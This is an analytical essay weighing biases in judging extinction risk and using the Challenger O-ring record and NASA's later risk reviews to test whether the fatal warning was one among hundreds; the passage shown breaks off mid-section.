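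Participants also paid too little attention to how low the chance of survival already was. Elga and colleagues described the answers with a simple formula that has one weight for a risk's present survival chance and another for how much money can improve it. Participants' weight on improvement was about 80 percent of the weight that best reproduced the optimal answers, but their weight on the present survival chance was only about 27 percent of the corresponding weight. So people understood that they should spend where money improves the chance of survival most, but not that an extra percentage point is worth more for a risk with a low survival chance.

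Presenting the problems differently didn't improve people's answers on average. One group saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of it happening. A second group also saw the number that chance would be multiplied by if the whole budget went to preventing that disaster, which makes the best choice much easier to find. However, 59 percent of the second group failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision makers several complete budgets, each labelled with the overall chance of survival, so that nobody has to do the multiplication.

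A division of money that looks bad can lower the chance of survival only slightly. In the version of the example where A starts at 30 percent, splitting the money equally gives a 30.0 percent chance of survival, compared with 30.4 percent for the best division. Spreading money across dangers is also often wise in real life, because the first million spent on a neglected danger usually achieves more than the tenth. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of constant returns is unrealistic, although they told participants about it.

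The mistake matters most to people who are already pessimistic. In the experiment, the chance of surviving a risk could be as low as 1 percent. If humanity instead has a 90 percent chance of surviving risk A and a 99 percent chance of surviving risk B, adding a percentage point to A's chance is worth only 1.1 times as much as adding one to B's. Someone who ignored the multiplication and bought the most percentage points would do almost as well as an expert. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people misunderstand how survival chances combine, but it provides little evidence about whether they would waste money on risks they think are small.

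### How bad would extinction be?

Elga and colleagues told participants to aim for survival, but people may value it less when no one sets that goal for them. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second would prevent everything humanity might still achieve.

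In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public a similar question about catastrophes that kill 80 or 100 percent of people. Participants thought extinction should be prevented, but most saw a larger difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying than between 80 and 100 percent dying. More agreed with Parfit when asked to consider the long-term consequences, or when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. The researchers concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and don't think much about the lost future.

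The majority may not have been mistaken. If only people alive today count, the smaller catastrophe really is the bigger step, because it kills 80 percent of them and the larger one adds only the remaining 20 percent. Whether people who might never be born should also count is an ethical question that experiments can't settle. But the change in answers after a prompt suggests that many participants cared about the future once they thought of it. If so, their first answers understated the value of human survival by their own standards.

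Some people may also have trouble feeling the difference between large numbers. Yudkowsky's chapter on global risks describes a study that asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Three groups were told that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were at risk, and they said they would pay an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively. Psychologists call this scope neglect. The usual explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and pay according to how that picture makes them feel. Yudkowsky argued that extinction is even harder to grasp and puts people in a different frame of mind, in which those who would never hurt a child may calmly say that perhaps the human species doesn't deserve to survive.

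If people neglect scope, they will pay too little to prevent very large disasters. But each person in the bird study saw only one of the three numbers and had nothing to compare it with. Anyone who saw all three would probably pay more to save 200,000 birds than to save fewer. A government comparing a flood with a pandemic sees both numbers, so it may judge them better than the bird study suggests.

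Many people think about the end of the world, but not always in ways that make them want to prevent it. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 1,409 US adults by Matthew Billet and colleagues. Nearly a third of respondents believed the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers deliberately recruited people of several religions, so the figure may not hold for the whole country.

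Participants also read about one type of global risk, such as pandemics, nuclear war or unregulated artificial intelligence. Those who thought the world would end soon rated the risk as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget. Those who expected a divine power to end the world were less willing to do so. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk but were also more supportive of extreme measures, which the researchers couldn't explain.

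The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories, but the survey can't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes. Its results make it harder to claim that people in general ignore the danger because extinction has never happened, since a large minority expect it soon. Someone who expects God to bring about extinction also has a reason not to pay for prevention, even if they judge its price correctly.

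### Biases that inflate concern

Other biases make people worry too much. Sunstein (2002) cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee on how strong emotions affect judgments of risk. According to *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, participants would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of an electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty, which is less frightening, they would pay 18 times as much to avoid the higher chance as the lower one.

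If avoiding a 99 percent chance of a shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 percent chance should be worth about 10 cents, so people offered roughly 70 times too much. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* concludes that people facing a small chance of something dreadful tend to take excessive precautions. Human extinction is a dreadful possibility, and many estimates of its probability are low. By this reasoning, people who can vividly imagine a nuclear winter or a runaway machine would pay far too much to prevent it.

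But the same result also suggests that emotion could lead people to pay too little for prevention when the true chance of a catastrophe is high. Someone who offers $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock, and only $3 more to avoid a nearly certain one, is barely responding to the increase in danger. The dread of a brief pain to oneself may also be quite unlike whatever people feel about the death of billions.

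Detail can also make a danger seem more likely than it is. Yudkowsky's chapter describes a study of professional forecasters by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone, which could happen for many other reasons. A detailed account of how humanity might die out can mislead in the same way, because each added step makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly as told.

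By contrast, people tend to underestimate vague dangers. The chapter also notes that people underestimate the chance that at least one of many possible events will happen. If humanity faced ten independent risks, each with a 2 percent chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. People who dismiss each danger as very unlikely might never notice the total. So someone may underestimate the combined risk while overestimating the risk from one scenario described in detail.

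Correcting people's misjudgments about the size of a risk may not change their priorities. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman points out that campaigns against alarmism about terrorism or nuclear power assume that voters would care less if they stopped exaggerating the danger, and that scholars have little evidence for this assumption. A voter could know that terrorists kill few people and still want the government to spend heavily on stopping them because she thinks murder is worse than an accident.

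We also can't tell from a list of biases whether a particular estimate is too high or too low. Suppose a woman puts the chance of human extinction this century at 5 percent. One critic says dread has inflated her figure, and another says she underestimates the danger because nobody has lived through an extinction. Both could be right about her psychology. If dread doubled her estimate and inexperience halved it, the errors cancel out and she should stay at 5 percent. To find out whether they do, her critics would need an estimate of the risk itself and some idea of how strongly each bias affects people who think about extinction. They can't get either from experiments with birds, electric shocks and 10-cent tokens.

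## Was the warning before the Challenger launch one among hundreds?

The third premise of Yudkowsky's argument is that the fatal warning was one of many that looked just as serious. Experiments can't test this because it is a claim about the accident itself. NASA kept a list of parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and investigators published hundreds of pages of memos, test results and testimony about the part that failed. We can use these records to estimate how many warnings looked equally serious beforehand, although some of the numbers are missing.

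### The joint that failed

Each shuttle took off with the help of two solid rocket boosters. Morton Thiokol built them under the supervision of the Marshall Space Flight Center, a NASA centre in Alabama. Each booster reached the launch site in segments, which workers stacked and connected at three field joints. At each joint, a rim on one segment fitted into a groove on the next, and two rubber O-rings ran around the booster to keep the hot gas in. Putty on the inside shielded the rubber from the heat.

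When the booster ignited, pressure was supposed to push the first O-ring into the gap between the metal parts and seal it. If that ring failed, the second was supposed to seal the joint. But *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the Rogers Commission's report, describes a 1977 test in which the pressure bent the metal parts apart by as much as 0.052 inches (1.3 mm). Thiokol had expected the pressure to squeeze them together.

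An O-ring therefore had to spring outwards to fill a widening gap. In 1985 Thiokol tested how well O-rings sprang back at different temperatures by squeezing them between metal plates, then moving the plates apart at about the speed of a real joint. At 100°F (38°C) the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a real booster the gas also pushed on the ring, so the joint could still seal, but it had to do so in a fraction of a second. Thiokol thought the second ring would work as a backup during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, but had only a slight chance of working after 0.33 seconds.

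Marshall's engineers objected to the design early. In 1977 one of them, Leon Ray, called leaving it unchanged "unacceptable", and a memo he drafted the following January warned that leaks of hot gas could cause a catastrophic failure. Thiokol disputed how far the joint opened, and the two sides still disagreed when Challenger flew. For two years NASA classified the joint as having a working backup. On 17 December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring was unreliable and reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, NASA's label for a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew.

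NASA's rules required a backup for most parts, so the joint now needed a waiver, a formal decision to fly without meeting a safety requirement. Michael Weeks, an official at NASA headquarters, signed one in March 1983, a week before the next launch. He later told the commission that the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". His remark is some of the best evidence for premise 3, because it suggests that at least one senior official thought several other parts of the shuttle were more dangerous.

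### How managers came to accept the damage

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. After gas damaged two more rings on a flight in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that it could burn away at most 0.090 inches, because the flow would stop once the ring sealed. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held. Managers accepted the damage because of this margin, which was only about 5 percent. Later tests, however, suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal.

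In April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches into a ring in the joint between a booster and its exhaust nozzle, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The ring had never sealed, a case the calculation had left out, and the gas also damaged the backup ring. Thiokol extended its model to cover this case, and the flights continued. In the Rogers Commission's *Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Richard Feynman told Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, that the model followed the average of widely scattered data, so the real damage could easily be twice what it predicted. Mulloy said he had not been aware of that.

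Damage was routine by 1985. Eight of that year's nine shuttle flights came back with erosion, soot or signs of heat in a field joint or nozzle joint. The worst field-joint damage came on the coldest flight, in January, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) by Thiokol's calculation. Gas got past the first ring in two field joints and blackened the grease behind it. The next month Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely, but that the condition, though "not desirable", was "acceptable".

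Some of Thiokol's engineers disagreed. On 22 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the joints, warned that unless the problem was solved soon, NASA might take its business to a competitor or a flight might fail. On 31 July he wrote to the company's vice president of engineering about the nozzle ring that had never sealed. He said that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would mean loss of life. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the repair effort with the word "HELP!"

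Mulloy had also responded to the nozzle damage by placing a launch constraint on the shuttle in July 1985. The Rogers Commission's *The Silent Safety Program* describes the constraint as a response to a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it for each of the next six flights. Mulloy told the commission that he had not ignored the problem. Before each flight, his staff compared the latest damage with earlier flights and tests to check whether their reasons for flying still held. But they were judging safety partly by what earlier flights had survived, so each flight that returned made the next one look safer.

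NASA's rules required Mulloy's office to tell senior shuttle managers about the constraint, but it didn't. Challenger then flew without even a waiver, because five days before the launch Marshall's tracking system wrongly listed the problem as closed. Thiokol had asked for the closure while its engineers were still looking for a repair. Brian Russell, the engineer who made the request, told the commission he did so because he "was asked to do it."

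### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers in Utah recommended to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida that the shuttle not launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs the teleconference from testimony.

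Boisjoly argued that a cold ring would take longer to seal and that the backup might then fail too. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the cold flight had been much worse, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might force the shuttle to wait until April.

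Thiokol's staff left the call and talked among themselves for half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then asked the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Four managers reversed the recommendation not to launch. Lund later said that the company was used to proving its boosters were ready, but that evening had found itself trying to prove they would fail. Nobody told the two most senior officials responsible for the launch, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, about any of this.

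### Counting the comparable warnings

NASA's list of critical parts gives the largest count of possible warnings. The Los Angeles Times article *NASA to Study 2,000 Safety-Critical Parts* reports that Challenger had 748 Criticality 1 items, 617 of them with waivers. The other 131 were mainly large structures such as wings, which can't have backups and didn't need waivers. The table shows how the count falls under stricter definitions of a comparable warning.

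| Class of warning | Number |
|---|---|
| Criticality 1 items on Challenger | 748 |
| Criticality 1 items with waivers | 617 |
| Criticality 1 items with waivers, boosters only | 59 |
| Criticality 1 items that had been damaged in flight | No count |
| Criticality 1 items under a formal launch constraint | No count |
| Known safety objections from contractors to launching on 28 January | 2 |

The O-ring joint's waiver was one of 617, so premise 3 is right if each waiver counts as a warning. But NASA put parts on the list because of what would happen if they failed, however unlikely failure was. Its analysts assumed the worst conditions for every part, and a NASA safety director called the result pessimistic. Many parts of a car, including the steering column and the wheel bolts, could also kill the driver by failing, but a driver who hears one wheel grinding has only one warning.

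We would need to know how many of the 617 parts had shown signs of trouble, and the published record doesn't include that number. The commission's flight-by-flight table covers only the boosters' seals. Its report mentions at least one other serious fault, a wheel brake that failed on the flight just before Challenger's. The Challenger crew took off without knowing about it, although they were due to land on the same kind of brakes.

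There is no count of launch constraints either. They may have been common, because a 1980 Marshall rule treated every open problem with a critical part as a constraint until engineers had fixed it or had good reason to think it would not recur. The field joint that destroyed Challenger may not have been under a constraint. Mulloy had imposed the constraint because of the nozzle joint, and the Rogers Commission found that Marshall's report on the field joints listed none. Mulloy explained that the nozzle joint had seemed the more serious problem because gas had eroded a backup ring only in that joint.

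The last class, safety objections to launching that morning, is the smallest. Besides Thiokol's engineers, the Rogers Commission names one contractor that had such an objection. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carried the crew), was worried about ice on the launch pad. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, also raised concerns about the weather at sea, but that mainly threatened the recovery of the boosters' parachutes.

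These numbers may leave out equally alarming memos about other parts, because investigators went looking for documents about O-rings and had no reason to search as hard for memos about the other 616 parts. Even for the O-rings, they learned of the launch constraint only after their public hearings, when one of them came across a reference to it at Thiokol. At least one other danger was real. Insulating foam had been striking shuttles since the early flights, and in 2003 a piece of it fatally damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia.

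We can also easily choose ever stricter definitions because we know the O-rings will meet them. If a brake failure had killed the crew, a historian might have counted only parts that had failed on the previous flight and found few besides the brakes. The last class is less open to this objection because the engineers put themselves in it by opposing the launch before they knew how it would end.

It is harder to say how unusual such opposition was, because no one has published a count of earlier recommendations not to launch. Hardy testified that the argument on 27 January was much like discussions before many earlier flights. If contractors had often advised against launching and the flights had then gone well, the managers would have had some reason to discount the advice. But Lund said Marshall had never before put him in the position of proving that a booster would fail.

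### How dangerous was the cold?

During the teleconference, the managers looked at the temperatures of flights that had come back with damage. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damage or signs of heat in a field joint. Among the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, the Rogers Commission counted only three with such problems. Engineers could inspect only 19 of those 20 because one flight's boosters were lost at sea.

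If the seven flights with damage had been spread at random over the 23 that engineers could inspect, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest flights is about 1 in 250. But a change in testing may also have caused damage. From early 1984 technicians tested the field joints with air at a higher pressure, which could blow holes in the putty and let hot gas reach the rings. All four of the coldest flights came after this change. Six of the 15 flights from then on had field-joint damage, and the chance that those six would include the four coldest is about 1 in 90. The evidence linking cold to damage is therefore weaker once the change in testing is taken into account, but it is still substantial.

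In 1989 three statisticians used the 23 flights to estimate the risk of launching at 31°F (−1°C), the temperature of Challenger's joints. They put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at at least 13 percent. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F (16°C) would have reduced it to about 2 percent.

The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* works through a similar estimate as an example of a method NASA could use. It breaks a failure into four steps:

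1. Hot gas erodes the first ring. A curve fitted to the earlier flights gives a 95 percent chance of this in each joint at 31°F.
2. Gas blows past the eroded ring. This had happened to 7 of 24 eroded rings, or 29 percent.
3. The gas erodes the backup ring. This had happened in 2 of those 7 cases, also 29 percent.
4. The eroded backup ring fails. This had never happened, so the chance has to come from engineering judgement.

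Multiplying the first three figures gives about 0.079 for each joint. If q is the chance that an eroded backup fails, the chance that at least one of the six field joints fails is

1 − (1 − 0.079q)⁶.

If q is 25 percent, the result is about 11 percent. Boisjoly's "jump ball" suggests a q of about 50 percent, which would give about 22 percent. The first three figures are also uncertain. With q at 25 percent, the National Academies give a 90 percent interval of 1 to 11.8 percent for the whole estimate. They stress that the calculation is only an illustration.

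Both estimates depend on extending a curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. They also use mostly the same flights, so their similar answers don't confirm each other. Still, even the low end of the range was a serious risk. Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were much closer. If the 13 percent estimate is right, the risk from the field joints alone that morning was about 13 times what engineers estimated for an entire shuttle on an ordinary flight.

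### Could anyone have seen it without hindsight?

The statisticians used only data that existed before the accident, but they knew which part had failed and that cold was the suspected cause. Someone searching the same records in 1985 would have had other possible causes to consider. The Rogers Commission lists several things that had changed as the damage became more frequent, including the brand of putty, the leak test, the reuse of booster casings and the company in charge of assembly. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of quality assurance, told the commission that once somebody assembled the data properly, it "just jumps off the page at you", but by then he knew what to look for.

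Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, made the strongest claim that the danger was visible. In his book *Visual Explanations*, he argued that Thiokol's engineers had the right theory but presented it badly. Their 13 charts never showed temperature and damage together for all the flights. Tufte drew a graph that did, and wrote that if the engineers had shown it, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

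Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, replied that the engineers couldn't have drawn this graph. The engineers had O-ring temperatures for only two flights, at 53°F and 75°F. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and much other information in September 1985, but he received none of it. Even with air temperatures, the engineers would still have had to work out how cold the rings were on each flight. At the January 1985 launch, for example, the air had warmed to 64°F, but the rings were still at 53°F after several cold days.

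Robison and colleagues also argue that Tufte plotted the wrong kind of damage. His graph combined several kinds into one score, but the engineers mainly feared gas blowing past a ring that had not sealed, because this destroys rubber much faster than a jet of gas hitting a sealed ring. They add that Tufte mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures. That objection may not affect the statistical estimates, because the National Academies took the temperatures from the commission's table, which labels them as joint temperatures.

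Boisjoly had an obvious personal stake in this reply, but it is convincing about what the engineers could have shown that night. Tufte judged them by a graph that was easy to design once people had learned from the accident what the cause was and which damage mattered. His criticism is fairer when applied to NASA as an organisation, which could have collected the temperatures when Boisjoly asked for them.

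However, the engineers suspected cold before the accident. Thiokol had linked low temperature to the damage in February 1985 and then tested cold rubber. By January 1986 the engineers had evidence from two flights, the test results and a plausible explanation. They knew this was weak evidence for a precise prediction, so they proposed a simple rule that no shuttle should fly in colder conditions than any had flown in before. Robison and colleagues add that the engineers privately believed no shuttle should fly until the joint was repaired. They had lost that argument in August 1985, when NASA decided to keep flying during the redesign, so they asked only for a temperature limit.

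Mulloy had evidence against the warning. Four test boosters had fired successfully with O-rings at 47°F to 50°F, and in two laboratory tests an O-ring had sealed at 30°F. But the laboratory tests used cold gas and a scaled-down device instead of a real joint. This evidence gave managers some reason to doubt that a given joint would fail, but much less reason to be confident that all six would hold.

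### Ignored warnings or accepted ones?

The commission blamed people at Thiokol and NASA for not responding adequately to warnings about the seal and not passing on what they knew. It thought it very unlikely that senior officials would have approved the launch if they had known all the facts. Feynman compared the flights with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette. Each time a shuttle returned safely, managers took it as a reason to lower their standards a little, although they might only have been lucky.

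The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation. In an article for firefighters, Vaughan (1997) described "a pattern of early warning signs that were ignored or misinterpreted" at NASA. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, argues that misinterpretation was the main problem. Most of those involved followed NASA's procedures and believed that the joints were safe enough. Vaughan called this normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from safety norms because no disaster has followed it.

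On Vaughan's account, the warnings looked clear only afterwards. At the time they were mixed, because flights without damage followed flights with damage, and weak, because engineers couldn't say how much danger the damage implied. They also became routine, since people stop being alarmed by something that happens on nearly every flight. The record fits this description well. By late 1985, a manager had seen gas leak past an O-ring on both a cold day and a warm one, and all the shuttles had come back.

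Vaughan's view supports premise 3 for most of the joint's history, because it explains how competent people could see the damage as one more manageable problem. But it doesn't fit the fact that Mulloy's office broke a reporting rule by keeping the launch constraint to itself, or that Thiokol asked NASA to close a problem it had not solved. Feynman's explanation also doesn't require anyone to have been dishonest. A person can follow every procedure and still mistake a lucky escape for proof of safety, especially when the procedure requires them to compare each flight with the last.

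The accounts differ most over the teleconference. Mulloy testified that the launch broke none of NASA's existing temperature criteria and that the matter was for his own level of management to handle. Vaughan's explanation accounts for that answer, since managers had accepted the joint so many times that a new temperature limit looked arbitrary. However, the engineers' advice was unusual because it concerned conditions no shuttle had ever flown in and came from the people who knew the joint best. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, told the commission that he would have objected to the launch if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed it.

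### The price of waiting

The managers had to decide that night whether to launch in the morning or wait for warmer weather, not whether to repair the joint or make the whole shuttle safe. NASA had already postponed the launch that day because of crosswinds.

Mulloy's worry about April was exaggerated. Eight of the 24 earlier flights had taken off between November and February, and none had joints colder than 53°F, so the limit Thiokol proposed would not have delayed any earlier flight. A stricter limit of 60°F would have delayed three of the eight winter flights, probably until the next warm spell.

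If waiting would have reduced the chance of disaster from 13 percent to 2 percent, it was worthwhile unless it cost more than about a ninth of the value of the shuttle and the seven lives on board. A few days' delay can't have cost close to that much. Even someone who thought the danger was only 1 percent could have justified waiting. The same delay would also have dealt with Rockwell's concern about the ice.

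Premise 3 therefore fails for the decision to launch on 28 January. The engineers responsible for the O-rings had already singled them out from 617 dangerous parts. But a delay would have saved only this flight. The joint had also leaked on a warm day, and with a 2 percent risk per launch, NASA could have expected to lose a shuttle about once every 50 flights, even in good weather.

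## What would it cost to act on every warning that looks as serious?

Making later flights safe would have meant dealing with hundreds of other critical parts as well as the O-rings. Yudkowsky's fourth premise is that a general policy of caution costs far more than a single repair. Whether the policy is worth the money also depends on how much it would save.

### When a large bill is worth paying

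Hand's test for negligence also works as a rule for deciding whether to act on a warning before anything has gone wrong. Under this rule, acting is justified when the expected loss exceeds the cost of acting. Suppose there are 100 warnings, each of which costs 1 unit to resolve and has a 1 percent chance of leading to a disaster. Resolving them all costs 100 units and prevents one disaster on average, so it is worth the money if a disaster costs 200 units but not if it costs 50.

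After a 200-unit disaster that 1 unit of precaution would have prevented, the return on caution looks like 200 to 1. Beforehand, when the disaster had a 1-in-100 chance of happening, the expected return was only 2 to 1. The precaution was still worthwhile, but its return looks a hundred times larger in hindsight. If the disaster costs 50 units instead, the return looks like 50 to 1 afterward, even though a policy of spending 1 unit on every such warning would be expected to lose half its money.

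If the warnings concern separate disasters, their number doesn't affect whether resolving them all is worthwhile. Resolving a thousand would cost 1,000 units and prevent an expected loss of 2,000. The number does matter when all the warnings concern the same thing, such as a shuttle on a single flight, because the shuttle can be lost only once. With 100 warnings, the chance that at least one is fatal is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The expected loss is then 127 units, so resolving them all is still worthwhile. With 200 warnings, the expected loss rises only to 173 units, while the cost of resolving them rises to 200. A long list of warnings can therefore make it not worthwhile to resolve them all, but establishing this requires comparing the total cost with the expected loss.

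### Ranking the warnings

Premise 4 assumes that the warnings look equally serious, and NASA's procedures made them look more equal than they were. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), an audit that the Rogers Commission had recommended, found that 2,369 items were in the two most critical classes before the accident. These included Criticality 1 items and parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle if their backups also failed. NASA's instructions treated them all alike, and its managers argued that all deserved the same attention because any of them could kill the crew. The auditors thought this could make the shuttle less safe, because it took senior managers' time away from the failures most likely to happen.

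The audit also gives part of a count missing from the accident investigation: before Challenger, Criticality 1 parts on the orbiters had failed 56 times in flight. This lends some support to premise 3, since the O-rings were clearly not the only critical parts with problems. But 56 is far fewer than 2,369, and it counts failures, not parts, so one part could account for several. None of the 56 failures had the disastrous result that NASA's analysts assumed. If each had carried a 5 percent chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of getting through all 56 would have been about 6 percent, so the average risk per failure was probably below 5 percent.

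Ranking warnings by risk can make a general policy much cheaper. According to the National Research Council, analysts of a modern nuclear power plant typically identify several million sequences of events that could melt the core. Only 20 to 50 of these contribute much to the risk, and five to ten account for 90 percent of it. Suppose five of the 100 warnings in the earlier example carry 90 percent of the danger. The table shows what each group costs to resolve and what resolving it saves on average.

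| Warnings | Cost | Saving if a disaster costs 50 | Saving if a disaster costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five most dangerous | 5 | 45 | 180 |
| The other 95 | 95 | 5 | 20 |
| All 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 |

Resolving the five warnings is an excellent investment at either price, but resolving the other 95 is a poor one. A general policy of caution therefore looks most expensive to people who can't tell the two groups apart.

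NASA was slow to start ranking its risks. The National Research Council's *Letter Reports to the Administrator of NASA and NASA Response* show that the auditors asked for a ranking in January 1987, and that by April NASA had evaluated five methods. In July it told each project manager to list the 20 items that posed the greatest risk. The auditors still worried that the lists would be made in parallel with preparations for the next flight and might not affect them. Ranking also requires estimates of probability, and NASA had too few statisticians to make them.

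### What NASA did after Challenger

The review that followed the accident was close to a general policy of caution, at least on paper. According to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations of the Presidential Commission* (1987), the agency cancelled every waiver for an item whose failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. Its engineers then had to fix each item or justify it again. The main contractors re-examined their own hardware while other companies made parallel checks. Martin Marietta, for example, checked Morton Thiokol's work.

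The review nearly doubled the number of items in the list's two most critical classes. By November 1987 NASA estimated the total at 4,686 and had approved fewer than half of them. But much of the increase came from new rules that had analysts list identical components separately. In the turbopumps of the main engines, the number of critical items rose from 8 to 67. The turbopumps had not become eight times as dangerous, so the length of such a list is a poor guide to the danger or the cost of removing it.

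The shuttles did not fly again until 29 September 1988, 32 months after the accident. At the 1985 rate of nine flights a year, NASA lost about 24 flights to the grounding. The financial cost is harder to estimate, partly because many of the same people would have drawn salaries anyway. The review does not account for the whole delay, since engineers needed much of that time to redesign the booster joint.

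The National Research Council found that the review had little direct influence on the engineering changes to the shuttle, most of which engineers had begun before the analyses were ready. The review did uncover some further faults for NASA to deal with before the next flight. Examining everything can evidently take a great deal of work, and most of the improvement in safety can still come from fixing a much shorter list of known problems.

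The waivers then piled up again. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reports that Columbia took off in January 2003 with 1,672 waivers for critical systems, twice as many as Challenger. After Columbia was lost, NASA spent two years reviewing waivers of every kind and cut them from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Thousands had concerned parts that no longer flew, systems that engineers had redesigned or procedures that no longer applied. Others were duplicates, and a single type of problem could produce hundreds. Multiplying 6,000 waivers by the cost of an average repair would therefore have greatly overestimated the cost of acting on all of them.

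The insulating foam that destroyed Columbia was a familiar danger. A piece came off the fuel tank soon after launch and damaged a wing. When the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing, and all seven astronauts were killed. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes how the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a similar piece of foam at a press conference a few days later. He said, "We were comfortable with it," and doubted that the foam had caused the accident.

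Vaughan points out that NASA always stopped flying to fix a problem it saw as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. It was much less willing to stop for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to withstand. Some parts did not perform as expected on every mission, so studying all of them would have taken a lot of time and money. In practice, NASA accepted the delay and expense once a danger was obvious, which in the case of foam was too late.

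### Would repairing the joint have been enough?

NASA later estimated how dangerous the shuttle had been at each stage of its history by applying the risk model it had built up over 30 years to earlier versions of the shuttle (Hamlin, 2011, *Shuttle Risk Progression*). The estimated risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents, and by the end it was almost ten times lower than at the start.

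A newspaper account of the study, quoted by collectSPACE, put the chance of losing the shuttle at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, put it at 1 in 12 for the first flight and say the redesign after Challenger reduced the total risk by about 40 percent.

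If the risk was 10 percent per flight before the redesign, it was therefore about 6 percent afterwards. At that rate, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in the next 25 flights was 1 − 0.94²⁵, or about 79 percent. Repairing only the joint in 1985 would have prevented the Challenger accident, but it would have left at least this much risk, because the redesign covered more than the joint. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's point that the lesson of Challenger was broader than O-rings.

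These estimates are probably somewhat too high. If they were right, NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of getting through the 24 flights before Challenger without losing a shuttle. After Challenger, it flew 87 more flights safely before losing Columbia. Hindsight may also have raised the estimates, since analysts who know about two accidents give more weight to the faults that caused them. But even if the true risk was half as large as estimated, repairing one joint would not have made the shuttle safe.

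The same figures suggest that the long grounding was worthwhile. Cutting the risk of loss from 10 to 6 percent per flight prevents an average of one loss every 25 flights. Each of the two accidents grounded the shuttles for roughly two and a half years, so preventing one more would save about as many flights as were lost to the first grounding. That leaves out the value of the crew and the vehicle. If the estimates are double the true risk, recovering the lost time would have taken 50 flights instead of 25, and NASA flew more than 50.

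After the Columbia disaster, reviewers quoted by SpaceRef concluded that poor leadership and management had generally made the shuttle's return to flight more complicated, costly and lengthy than necessary. An organisation's spending on caution after a disaster is therefore a rough upper limit on what a well-run policy of the same kind would have cost.

### Dangers missing from the list

Acting on every warning protects people only from dangers that somebody has noticed and taken seriously. Benjamin and colleagues developed a way to estimate how much danger a risk assessment leaves out because analysts don't know about it or don't appreciate how serious it is. For the shuttle, it works as follows:

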